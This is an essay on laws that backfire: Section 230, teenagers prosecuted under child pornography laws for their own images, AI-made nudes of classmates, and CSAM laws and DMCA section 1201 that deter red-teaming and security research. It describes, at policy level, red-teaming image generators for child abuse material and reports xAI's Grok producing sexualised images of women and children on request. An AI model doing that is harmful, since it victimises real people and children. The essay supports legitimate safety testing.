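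Since the Supreme Court's refusal, NCOSE's *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In* has called for the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would end the whole immunity after two years. The hotel standard, a form of negligence, would remove one of the two bad incentives, because a website could no longer protect itself by not looking if a court would ask what it ought to have seen. It would strengthen the other, because a moderator's honest mistake could expose the company to a lawsuit, and the safest response is to close the section, as Craigslist did with its personal ads. If Section 230 lapsed, courts would be free to return to the rulings of the 1990s, which held Prodigy responsible for users' posts because it moderated them but did not hold CompuServe responsible, because it had no moderators.

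## Child pornography charges against teenagers for their own images

Researchers have struggled to measure the rates of violence at issue in the dispute over FOSTA-SESTA, but published court opinions document how child pornography laws have harmed people they were meant to protect. American appeals courts have upheld findings that teenagers produced or distributed child pornography by making or sharing pictures of themselves. The current term for such images is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but most of the statutes and charges still use "child pornography."

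The cases multiplied when phones got cameras and teenagers began "sexting" (sending nude or sexual pictures by phone or over the internet). *The Failure of Sexting Criminalization* (Wood, 2009) reported arrests in ten states by February 2009. *Prosecuting Sexting as Child Pornography* (Levick and Moon, 2010) listed news reports of prosecutions in thirteen.

### An offence defined by the picture

Maryland's statute is typical. It forbids a "person" to knowingly distribute any visual representation of a minor, meaning anyone under 18, engaged as a subject in sexual conduct. The prosecutor does not have to prove who took the picture, why, whether anyone was paid, whether the minor objected or whether the defendant wished to exploit a child. A 16-year-old who sends a sexual video of herself therefore commits the offence.

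Legislatures had reasons to leave those other elements out. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court let states punish the distribution of child pornography without proving that it was obscene. The justices reasoned that a picture permanently records the child's abuse and that circulating it adds to the harm. They also noted that producers work in secret while sellers have to be visible, so the practical way to stop production is to shut down the market. Police who seize a picture seldom know the child's name. The Court of Appeals of Maryland pointed out in *In re S.K.* (2019) that if consent were a defence, prosecutors with a foreign picture would have to establish the age of consent where it was taken, usually without a witness.

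That reasoning assumes that an adult made the images, and a later amendment made this assumption more important. Maryland's 1978 law covered children under 16, the state's age of consent. In 1989 the legislature raised the limit to 18 "to send a message to people who would exploit minors", as one delegate put it, but left the age of consent at 16. Since then, it has been legal for a 16-year-old in Maryland to have sex but a felony to send a friend a video of it. Kimpel (2017) makes the same point about a Florida couple whose photographs would have been legal if the couple had been two years older.

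### What the courts made of the legislature's purpose

That couple, 16-year-old A.H. and her 17-year-old boyfriend, took 117 photographs of their own sexual activity in March 2004 and emailed them from her home to another computer. They showed the photographs to nobody else. The state charged both with producing child pornography. A.H. pleaded no contest and received probation, but reserved the right to argue that the charge violated her right to privacy under Florida's constitution.

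In *A.H. v. State* (2007), the Florida District Court of Appeal ruled two to one against A.H., a teenager prosecuted over photographs of herself and her boyfriend having sex. The majority reasoned that teenage romances end and teenagers boast, so neither of them could reasonably expect the pictures to stay private. It also held that the legislature meant to protect minors like them "from their own lack of judgment". Judge Padovano, dissenting, thought the state had used a law designed to protect children from abuse by others "to punish a child for her own mistake". Florida's supreme court had ruled in 1995 that the state could not prosecute a minor for having sex with another minor, and he saw no reason to treat a private photograph of the act differently.

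The majority's worry about leaks was reasonable. *Stemming Sexting* (Eraker, 2010) describes two girls, one of them 13, who killed themselves after schoolmates passed on pictures that each had sent to one boy. But that is a reason to punish people who pass the pictures on, and A.H.'s boyfriend had not done so.

In *State v. Gray* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered a much less sympathetic defendant. Eric Gray, who was 17 and already a registered sex offender, had been making harassing calls to a 22-year-old woman for a year when he sent her an unsolicited picture of his genitals. The majority read "person" in the child pornography statute to include the minor in the picture, citing the legislature's declared interest in suppressing such material at every stage from production to sale. Gray received 30 days' confinement, 150 hours of community service and a new order to register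 as a sex offender. Prosecutors had also charged him with telephone harassment, which described what he had done to the woman, but they dropped that charge once the judge found him guilty on the child pornography charge.

Three judges dissented, relying on Gebardi v. United States, a 1932 US Supreme Court decision about a law against transporting women across state lines for prostitution. The Court had held that the government could not prosecute a woman for conspiring in her own transportation, because Congress had written the law to protect her. The dissenters read the decision to mean that, in general, a legislature has to state explicitly that it wants to punish the people a law protects. Otherwise, they argued, the state could prosecute a 12-year-old whom an adult had groomed into sending him pictures. The majority replied that Gebardi concerns accomplices and that Gray had acted alone.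 It declined to decide whether two teenagers who willingly exchange pictures commit the offence.

Maryland's highest court decided a case of this kind. S.K., a 16-year-old girl, was in a group chat with her two best friends, where they tried to outdo one another with silly pictures. She sent them a one-minute video of herself in a consensual sexual act. After a quarrel, one of the friends, a 17-year-old boy, went to the police officer assigned to the school. He testified that he was worried about her. The other friend testified that he had spread the video and bragged around school that S.K. would go to jail. When the officer came to see S.K., she believed he was there to stop the video from circulating. She cried and gave him a written statement that she was in the video and had sent it to only two people.

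By the time of her hearing, the state had charged S.K. but neither of her two friends. A juvenile court found that she had distributed child pornography, a felony for which an adult faces up to ten years in prison. It ordered electronic monitoring, supervised probation, weekly drug tests and an anger management class, but did not order her to register as a sex offender. The Court of Appeals upheld the finding. It acknowledged that the 1978 law was aimed at people who used children in commercial pornography, but every amendment since had widened the law, and the judges refused to add an exception that the legislature had not. They also upheld a charge of displaying obscene material to her two friends, who were minors, by holding that a video file is a "film". Judge Hotten dissented, pointing out that S.K. had missed a month of school in distress and arguing that nothing in the legislative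 history showed an intent to prosecute minors for consensual conduct.

The majority asked the legislature to reconsider. A bill to exempt minors had already stalled in committee that spring. In January 2021, UB Law Forum's *From LOL to OMG* still called for an exception.

Teenagers won a federal case from Pennsylvania, but the judges did not need to discuss the legislature's purpose. Staff at a school in Tunkhannock found pictures of girls on boys' phones and gave the phones to the district attorney, George Skumanick. According to *Send Me a Picture Baby, You Know I'd Never Leak It* (Briggs, 2012), Skumanick wrote to the parents offering a choice between felony charges and an education programme, with a $100 fee and probation. About twenty teenagers received the offer, including a girl photographed in a bathing suit and two in opaque white bras. The girls' course was to teach them "what it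 means to be a girl in today's society", and each girl had to write an essay on why she had done wrong. Every family signed except those of three girls, who sued.

In Miller v. Mitchell (2010), named after Skumanick's successor, the Third Circuit blocked the prosecution of the one girl the state had not already promised to leave alone. The court found that prosecuting her would probably be retaliation for refusing the course, that the essay was compelled speech, and that the course interfered with her mother's right to bring her up (Hilden, 2010). The state also lacked probable cause to charge her because there was no evidence that she had distributed the picture, according to ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit Bars Child Porn Prosecution of Teen in Sexting Photo*. The trial court made the ban on prosecuting her permanent the following month. The appeals judges never decided whether the picture counted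 as child pornography, as Levick and Moon note, so the case offered little reassurance to a girl in the same position who had sent her picture to someone.

### How common it was

The best estimate of how often police treated teenagers this way comes from Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell's *How Often Are Teens Arrested for Sexting?* (2012). They surveyed 2,712 American police agencies by post, then interviewed investigators about 675 cases from 2008 and 2009, each involving a sexual image made by a minor that the investigators considered child pornography under their state's law. From this sample, they estimated that there were 3,477 cases nationally over the two years, with a margin of error of about 200.

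The researchers sorted the cases by what else had happened. "Aggravated" cases involved an adult, or a minor who acted maliciously, abusively or without the other's consent. In Wolak and colleagues' "experimental" cases, no adult took part and nobody meant harm or recklessly misused the image. Multiplying their percentages gives rough national totals:

| Who was involved | Cases, 2008–2009 | Share with an arrest | Cases with an arrest |
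|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | 1,250 | 62% | 780 |
| Only minors, with malice, abuse or no consent | 1,080 | 36% | 390 |
| Only minors, "experimental" | 1,150 | 18% | 210 |

The last row covers the couples and friends whom critics usually have in mind, with about 100 cases a year that involved an arrest. A survey from the same period found that 4 percent of 12- to 17-year-olds with phones had sent a nude or nearly nude picture of themselves. Even that figure, the lowest of several estimates, implies roughly 700,000 teenagers. Sex-offender registration applied in only a few unusual cases. The United States was not prosecuting teenagers en masse for sexting in these years, and the largest group of arrests was in cases involving adults, where the statutes worked more or less as legislatures intended.

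The same figures show that restraint by the police and prosecutors, rather than the statutes, kept the number down. Officers believed that all 1,150 experimental cases met the legal definition of child pornography, but made no arrest in more than four-fifths of them. The count leaves out about twenty teenagers in Tunkhannock who faced a felony threat but were never charged, as well as any case that did not reach the police. S.K.'s statement to the officer helped establish that she had sent the video. A.H. had told the police that she feared what her boyfriend might do with the photographs, and the appeals court cited this as a reason she could not expect them to stay private. A girl who knows of such cases has a reason not to ask for help when her picture starts to circulate. This could discourage the reports the law depends on, but that is an inference from two cases.

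There is also little sign that the threat of prosecution deterred anyone. Eraker describes a county prosecutor who visited an Ohio school and warned students that sending nude pictures of themselves could mean twenty years in jail. A 15-year-old at the school later sent such pictures to classmates and pleaded guilty. This is only one case, but sexting grew despite the threat. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2019) reported a review of 39 studies, with 110,380 participants, in which 14.8 percent of teenagers had sent a sexual image or message and 27.4 percent had received one.

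### Repairs, and the case against half of them

The academy also counted 23 states where the authorities could still prosecute sexting between teenagers as child pornography, and 27 that had passed softer laws. In its opinion, published that August, the Maryland court put the number of states without such a law at 21 but listed 23. Both counts are now out of date by at least one state, because Massachusetts, which was on the court's list, passed a law in 2024 that steers teenagers towards an education programme instead of a felony record.

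The 27 softer laws do not all decriminalise sexting, although the academy's summary describes them as essentially doing so. Some states define a lesser offence, including Connecticut, where a minor who has or sends such a picture can face a misdemeanour. Others, such as New York, allow teenagers to take a course instead of going through a juvenile case. Arkansas gives minors affirmative defences, which the accused has to raise and support. Colorado's 2017 law comes closest to a close-in-age exception. A juvenile who keeps a picture that someone of similar age willingly shared commits a civil infraction, with a fine of up to $50 or a course on the risks. The law came too late for a Colorado boy known as T.B., who had exchanged nude pictures with two girls in 2012 and 2013. Police found the pictures when they arrested him on an unrelated sexual assault charge, and he had to register as a sex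 offender for conduct that the new law would have treated as a minor infraction.

Florida's attempt to fix this problem shows how easily a reform can fail to solve it. By 2012, the state's statutes included a separate sexting offence, under which a first violation is not a crime and can bring as little as eight hours of community service. But the section covers nudity and lets prosecutors use other laws when the picture shows sexual conduct. A.H.'s photographs showed sexual conduct, so she could still face the felony charge today.

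The main objection to lesser offences is that they may bring more teenagers into court. A prosecutor who would never charge two 15-year-olds with a felony may be willing to send them a ticket. If a lesser offence had existed in 2008 and police had used it in half of the experimental cases, about 575 cases would have ended in a formal proceeding instead of 210, and most of the additional teenagers would have been people whom officers had previously sent home. The best evidence for this objection is the Tunkhannock programme, a diversion scheme that drew in a girl photographed in a bathing suit, whom no court was likely to convict of anything. Levick and Moon, who worked for a legal charity that supported the Tunkhannock girls in court, argue that any juvenile record exposes a teenager to stigma and lasting consequences for behaviour that is normal at that age.

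A ticket is still far better than a felony for anyone who would otherwise have been charged with one, and some of the 210 were. Judging whether the lesser offences have done more good than harm would require comparing how many cases police handled before and after each state changed its law. Wolak and colleagues supply only a national baseline from before most of the changes. Full exemption avoids this trade-off. In *Teenagers, Sexting, and the Law*, Strasburger, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) argue that the police should stay out of consensual sexting between teenagers and leave it to parents, schools and doctors. Such an exemption would have protected A.H. but not Gray, whose picture was unwelcome. S.K.'s case is less clear, because she sent the video to friends who had not asked for it but did not seem to mind.

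### Germany takes away the prosecutor's discretion

American teenagers avoided charges mainly because officials chose not to bring them. In 2021 Germany accidentally took that choice away from its own prosecutors. Section 184b of its criminal code covers sexual images of children under 14. After a series of serious abuse cases, the German parliament raised the minimum sentence for possessing or distributing such images to one year in prison, starting that July. German law classes any offence with a one-year minimum as a felony, and prosecutors cannot drop a felony case because the guilt is slight, or close it in return for a payment.

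The justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, at first resisted the change, arguing that minor cases needed a milder response, but gave way under public pressure. The minor cases that followed involved parents who forwarded a picture from a class chat to warn other parents, and teachers who passed one on to raise the alarm. Both counted as distributing child pornography. In Rhineland-Palatinate, prosecutors charged a teacher who had obtained an intimate video of a 13-year-old pupil to warn the girl's mother. Nobody doubted her motive, but it was irrelevant to the offence, which carried a minimum sentence of one year.

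In May 2024 the Bundestag lowered the minimum sentence to three months for possession and six months for distribution, and left the maximum sentences unchanged. Prosecutors could again drop minor cases. The correction took three years, which is quick for technology law, and it supports Hirschman's view that legislatures can notice a backfire and undo it. Judges and prosecutors had pressed for the change, and they were more likely to be heard than a 16-year-old with a sealed juvenile file. The amendment did not redefine the offence, however. A parent who forwards a picture as a warning still commits it and depends on a prosecutor to drop the case, and the lower minimum also applies to people who trade in images of real abuse.

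German teenagers already faced less risk of prosecution. A separate section of the criminal code covers pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds, and it exempts people who make them only for their own use with the consent of everyone shown. A.H. and her boyfriend would probably not have committed a crime under German law.

### Classmates and AI-made nudes

Since 2023 schools have had to deal with pupils using AI apps to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into nude pictures. The results look like sexting pictures, but the classmates never posed for them. In December 2023 police in Miami arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, on felony charges of sharing such pictures of their classmates, under a Florida law against circulating altered sexual images without consent. A year later prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two boys over fake nudes of about 60 girls, most of whom attended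 the same private school. Juvenile courts do much of their work in private, so less is known about the outcomes of such cases than about the charges.

Courts had left some doubt about whether the older statutes covered such images. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on pictures that merely appeared to show minors, because no real child was involved in making them. Gray relied on that decision in Washington, but his argument failed because his picture showed a real minor. A fake nude of a classmate falls between these two cases, because the body is invented but the girl is real and recognisable. Federal law already covered altered pictures of identifiable minors, and by the summer of 2025 more than forty states had criminalised AI-made or computer-edited CSAM. In April 2025 New Jersey banned making or sharing deceptive AI-generated media, with penalties of up to five years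 in prison. In May the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate fakes without consent.

Some of these statutes, including Florida's 2022 law and the federal Act, depend on the absence of consent, so they cover a boy who makes a fake but not a consenting couple who play with filters. Other states have simply added AI images to the definition of child pornography, which again exposes teenagers to charges over images of themselves. Maryland did so in April 2019, when it extended its possession offence to computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real child under 16, partly with deepfakes in mind. A bill to exempt teenagers like S.K. died in committee in the same session. Under a law defined by what the image shows, a girl who saves a fake nude of herself to show the head teacher has possessed child pornography, just as the German teacher had.

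A teenager who makes a fake nude of someone else has wronged that person, whereas A.H. had wronged no one, so the argument for exempting teenagers altogether is much weaker in these cases. The argument about proportionate punishment still applies, because the statutes treat a 13-year-old who makes such an image in an afternoon with a free app as a child pornographer. Adults can also still punish the wrong child. In Louisiana in 2025, a 13-year-old girl hit a boy on the school bus whom she accused of showing others an AI-made nude of her. The school expelled her. The authorities eventually charged two boys under a new state law on AI images.

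## Child abuse image laws and the testing of AI models

Prosecutors have used child abuse image laws to bring felony charges against teenagers who took sexual photographs of themselves. The same laws create a similar risk for people who test whether an AI image generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Suppose a company is about to release a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It has trained the model to refuse requests for sexual images of children, and it wants to know whether the refusals hold up. The natural check is red teaming, which means trying, with good intent, to make a system do what it should not. If a safeguard fails, the tester has found the flaw the company was looking for, but has also committed a crime by creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). When legislatures wrote these laws, hardly anyone could have made such a picture while trying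 to prevent one.

Even an unsuccessful test may be risky in the United States. In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, says that a tester who prompts a model for such images is technically requesting the production of child pornography. Altered images of real children are a federal crime, while wholly invented ones are illegal only if they are obscene, and a tester cannot know beforehand which kind a model will produce. The Justice Department has used the obscenity law in at least half a dozen cases over AI images. British law is simpler and stricter. It covers any indecent image of a child that "appears to be a photograph", according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

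The company's incentives resemble those of website owners under FOSTA-SESTA, whose moderators' work could become evidence against them. A company that never tests has no illegal pictures on its machines and no employee who made them. If a customer later makes one, a prosecutor charging the company has to show what its staff knew or intended.

Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, studied German law with the help of two cybercrime prosecutors. They found that a developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative may be liable for supporting a user's crime if they acted with at least conditional intent, which roughly means foreseeing the crime and accepting it. The quality of the model's content moderation can affect whether they are liable. German managers therefore have a legal reason to build safeguards,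 but the study concerns images that users make and does not consider whether staff may create abuse images to test those safeguards.

### How much testing the law prevents

The main evidence of a chilling effect comes from a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025. Its summary, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, concludes that legal risk is hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that only eight of the interviewees worked for online platforms, a group that included AI companies. Most of the rest were people such as charity staff, academics, police officers and providers of school training. The researchers recruited mainly through their existing contacts and could not secure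 an interview with any firm that sells red teaming.

So the finding probably rests on fewer than ten people with direct knowledge, and some of them had an interest in the answer. A company that has tested little would rather blame the statute than its own priorities, much as Hillman's car dealers blamed the leasing law for higher prices. Pfefferkorn reports that individual employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs. The fear may exceed the real danger, since she also reports that prosecutors have seldom enforced the CSAM laws against companies that host such material. But a chilling effect depends on what people fear, and a company's lawyers will consider the statute's wording as well as the record of prosecutions.

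Better evidence that these laws hinder testing comes from outside the AI industry, from people who have no obvious reason to make excuses. David Rust-Smith is a senior engineer at Thorn, a charity that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), he says his team would do more red teaming if it could, but holds back because "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". When one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who may lawfully store and review child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Mithani writes that the US federal government has authorised only one organisation to handle CSAM, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A report that President Biden commissioned also identified the legal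 barrier.

None of this shows how much testing the law prevents. Some companies test anyway. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, and in 2024 Meta, Microsoft and others agreed to principles drawn up by Thorn that include such testing. Few companies discuss the work publicly, and outsiders cannot tell whether this is because they fear drawing a prosecutor's attention or because they have little to describe.

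Developers also can't easily avoid the problem by filtering the training data, because someone has to check the finished model. Early results from a team that includes Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University suggest that a model can still produce a concept after its developers have removed most examples of it.

### Grok

On 29 December 2025 the social network X launched a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked it to show women, and sometimes children, wearing bikinis or less. Reuters journalists counted 102 such requests in one ten-minute period, and Grok fulfilled about a fifth of them.

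The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over eleven days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The group found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in the full 4.6 million, or one every 41 seconds. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any classification mistakes. The number of illegal images was probably lower, because "sexualised" is a broader category than CSAM. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that 29 of the 101 were still publicly accessible on 15 January. A separate review by The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, while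 the group estimated just over three million of men, women and children.

On 12 January Pfefferkorn published an opinion article in the Times, which Stanford HAI, her institute, lists under the title "There's One Easy Solution To The A.I. Porn Problem". She wrote that companies like xAI can and should test their models more rigorously, but are afraid to because current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. According to Newser's summary, she asked Congress to hold immediate hearings on Grok and start work on a safe harbour. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post about the article on the blog Pixel Envy, expressed doubt that xAI wants a safer model.

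The doubt seems justified, and Grok is a poor example of the problem Pfefferkorn describes. About a dozen people who worked on training the chatbot had told Business Insider months earlier that they had seen many users ask for AI-made CSAM, so the company did not need a test to learn that people would try. Testers could have found Grok's most visible failing, that it would undress strangers on request, without creating an illegal picture of a child. X also restricted the feature without any change in the law. It limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Pfefferkorn herself said that xAI seemed to be an outlier among large platforms, most of which are more averse to risk.

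Lack of effort therefore explains the Grok case better than fear of the law does. But this case is weak evidence about companies with more cautious lawyers, which are the ones a safe harbour would help. Pfefferkorn's proposal could lead those companies to test more, while a company that does not care what its product makes would still have no reason to test.

### The British repair

By late 2025 the British government had accepted that its law hindered the testing of AI models. On 12 November Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that companies testing models for CSAM are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" (Hanson, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2025). The government widened the bill's existing power to authorise such tests so that it also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. Later that month, supporters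 told the House of Lords that child-safety organisations as well as developers risked prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) let the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers, but leave most of the details to later regulations.

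| | What the Act settles | What it leaves to ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Only people the Secretary of State has authorised | Whom to authorise |
| What counts as testing | Checking whether a technology was built or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it | How an authorised tester must work |
| Which offences the defence can cover | A list that includes making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults | Changes to the list |
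| Control of testers | Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, and suspend or withdraw it | The conditions, the fees, and any fines for breaking the conditions |

The Act does not specify what kind of person or organisation qualifies for an authorisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. The government also promised that a group of experts would design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and support the researchers who have to look at them. The Act neither excludes university laboratories nor entitles them to an authorisation.

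Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026. They allow ministers to create a defence, but a tester is protected only after ministers have made regulations and authorised that tester. Until then, anyone who creates an illegal image during a test is in the same legal position as in 2025.

The order in which ministers bring the rest of the Act into force also matters. Section 72 will make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool intended for creating CSAM, with up to five years in prison. Offenders already adapt ordinary models for this purpose and sell them, and until now these tools have been legal. The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, and the wording supports this, since it covers only things "made or adapted for use for creating" such images. But a charity that obtains one of these tools to study it would possess an illegal item. It could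 defend itself at trial by proving that it acted to prevent or investigate crime, but an authorisation would settle the question in advance. When the Act passed, section 72 had no starting date, so ministers were free to have the testing defence ready first.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Child-safety campaigners welcomed the change but thought it required too little of companies. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, Britain's main child-protection charity, said testing "cannot be optional" and called for a duty on AI developers to use the new provision. According to UK Parliament papers, Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed an amendment that would have required online services, including generative AI models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create such images. The new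 offences in section 72 do not include this requirement.

The Grok case supports the campaigners' argument, since permission to test would probably have changed little at xAI. But a duty to test is only fair if a company can obey it without breaking another law, so a working legal defence must be in place first. A duty to assess risk, like Kidron's, is less demanding, because a company can do part of the assessment by reading user reports and studying what its filters catch. However, a company could formally comply with an assessment that nobody had checked against the model.

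Either way, testing new commercial products would address only part of the problem. Mithani writes that many AI-made abuse images come from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Most "nudify" apps are built on such a model, usually an old version of Stable Diffusion. Testing new products cannot remove the copies that offenders already have. The Stanford interviewees who worked on the front line at platforms believed that AI-made CSAM was still uncommon on their services. Elsewhere, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child abuse in 2025, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026).

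### Good faith or permission in advance

American proposals differ mainly in who decides that a test was legitimate, and when. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its CSAM possession law, but a state cannot protect companies from federal charges. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow safe harbour that would protect testers from prosecution nationwide. She would model it on the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep the material behind their CSAM reports for a year and passed the Senate by unanimous consent. OpenAI has proposed a safe harbour for testing done in good faith.

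The Justice Department could act without Congress by promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for security researchers in 2022. This would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw the promise, as President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work on a large scale. She has also found that some people in Washington object to a safe harbour because they see it as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

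A more serious objection is that offenders could use an exception as cover. If the law protected good-faith testing, a man caught with hundreds of AI-made abuse images could say he was testing the model, and he might have kept notes to make this look plausible. A jury would then have to judge his motives, a difficulty legislatures avoided by defining the offence by the picture. Pfefferkorn's answer is to protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would defeat the man's excuse unless he had such a job or contract, but Congress would have to define the eligible companies carefully to prevent him from registering his own.

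Authorisation in advance answers the objection more fully. The court only has to check whether the government had authorised the man before he made the pictures, not judge his motives. An offender who works for an authorised organisation remains a danger, but conditions on who may run a test, where the pictures are kept and when staff must destroy them could make misuse easier to detect.

Authorisation also has drawbacks. It is slow, while companies release new models every few months. Ministers choose who qualifies, so independent researchers need the government's approval to test a powerful company's model, and may have to pay a fee. Those who find embarrassing flaws may be the least likely to have official backing. Most leading developers are American, and British authorisation gives them no protection under US federal law, so a company with permission to test in London could still be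 committing a crime if it ran the same test in California.

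## The ban on circumventing digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress aimed it at people who copy films and music without paying, but researchers who look for security flaws in software have to break the same kinds of lock to find out whether a product is safe. They have had to worry about prosecution since the Act passed, while people who test AI models for illegal images have had a similar worry for only a few years.

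### An offence that needs no copying

In the 1990s film studios and record companies expected the internet to fill with free, perfect copies of their work. They responded with locks, such as the scrambling that stops an unlicensed player from showing a DVD. Somebody eventually breaks every lock, so they also wanted a law against breaking them. Congress distinguished access controls, which stop people from opening a work, from copy controls, which let people open it but limit what they can do with it. A slide presentation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17*, sets out the difference:

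| Kind of lock | Example | Breaking the lock | Supplying tools to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Scrambling that keeps a DVD from playing on an unlicensed machine | Banned | Banned |
| Copy control | A setting that lets a reader open an e-book but not print it | Not banned, though the copy may infringe copyright | Banned |

Ordinary copyright law depends on whether someone copied or changed a work without the right to do so. Under section 1201, getting past the lock can be enough to break the law, according to the law firm guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026). Suppose a lecturer buys a film on disc and breaks the scrambling to show her students a ten-second clip. Copyright law very likely allows the clip as fair use, its exception for purposes such as teaching and criticism, but breaking the scrambling is still unlawful unless an exemption covers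 it.

Congress had a practical reason for banning circumvention separately from infringement. A studio rarely learns that someone has copied a disc at home, but it can find the company selling software that unscrambles discs. Legislatures had used similar reasoning for child pornography, whose sellers are easier to catch than its producers. But a picture of abuse is harmful in itself, while the harm to a copyright owner from a broken lock depends on what someone then does with the work.

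The ban reaches far beyond films because copyright also covers computer programs. Manufacturers have since put software in cars, printers and pacemakers, so a digital lock on any of these now controls access to a copyrighted work. A researcher testing whether a stranger could take over a car's brakes may have to break such a lock.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue without proving that the defendant meant to infringe copyright or that the violation caused a financial loss. Courts can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool sold, so a firm that sells 10,000 copies of an unlocking program could owe between $2 million and $25 million. Breaking the law wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000 for a first offence. The criminal provision therefore largely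 excludes academics, but not consultants, whom clients pay to break locks.

### Exceptions for other people

Congress wrote seven permanent exceptions into the Act, for groups such as libraries and the police and for purposes such as encryption research. The one for security testing covers people who test a computer in good faith, with permission from its owner or operator and without breaking any other law. Judges must also consider whether the tester used the findings only to make that owner's system safer or shared them directly with the developer. The exception suits a consultant whom a bank hires to attack its network, but it is a poor fit for a researcher who buys a popular door lock, finds a flaw and publishes it to warn other owners.

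Congress also provided temporary exceptions for cases that the permanent ones miss. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, exempts classes of works where the ban is hurting lawful uses or probably will. Each exemption lasts three years unless somebody asks for it again, and it covers only the person who breaks the lock. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) confirms that the bans on supplying tools remain in force, so a researcher may be allowed to break a lock even though nobody is allowed to sell her a tool to do it.

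The Librarian of Congress granted two exemptions in the first round, in 2000. In the ninth, in 2024, the Register of Copyrights recommended more than two dozen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters of the law can take this growth as proof that the exemption process works, but it also means that the ban keeps prohibiting conduct that officials think harmless.

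### Threats, an arrest and a month's delay

In September 2000 a music industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, invited the public to try to remove the inaudible watermarks it planned to use against piracy. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported that they had defeated all four watermarks. They gave up the prize money to be free to publish, and prepared a paper for a conference in Pittsburgh. In April 2001 an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America warned Felten in a letter that publication could expose the team to legal action under the Act, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

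Felten then sued for a ruling that he was free to publish. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue him, and the team presented the paper that August, after a delay of only four months. The judge dismissed the case because the parties no longer had a dispute, so no court decided whether the threat had a legal basis. That summer the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken Intel's system for protecting digital video but would not publish the details because he feared liability under the Act.

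In July 2001 FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas after he gave a talk on the weaknesses of e-book security. The charges concerned a program he had helped write for his employer, ElcomSoft, though critics often describe the case as the arrest of a researcher for giving a talk. The program removed the restrictions on Adobe's e-books, and ElcomSoft sold it online. It was legal in Russia. Adobe had complained to the FBI but called for Sklyarov's release a week after the arrest, and he spent about three weeks in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him in exchange for his testimony and tried the company instead. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002 because the criminal provision covers only wilful violations. The foreman said jurors thought the program was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law.

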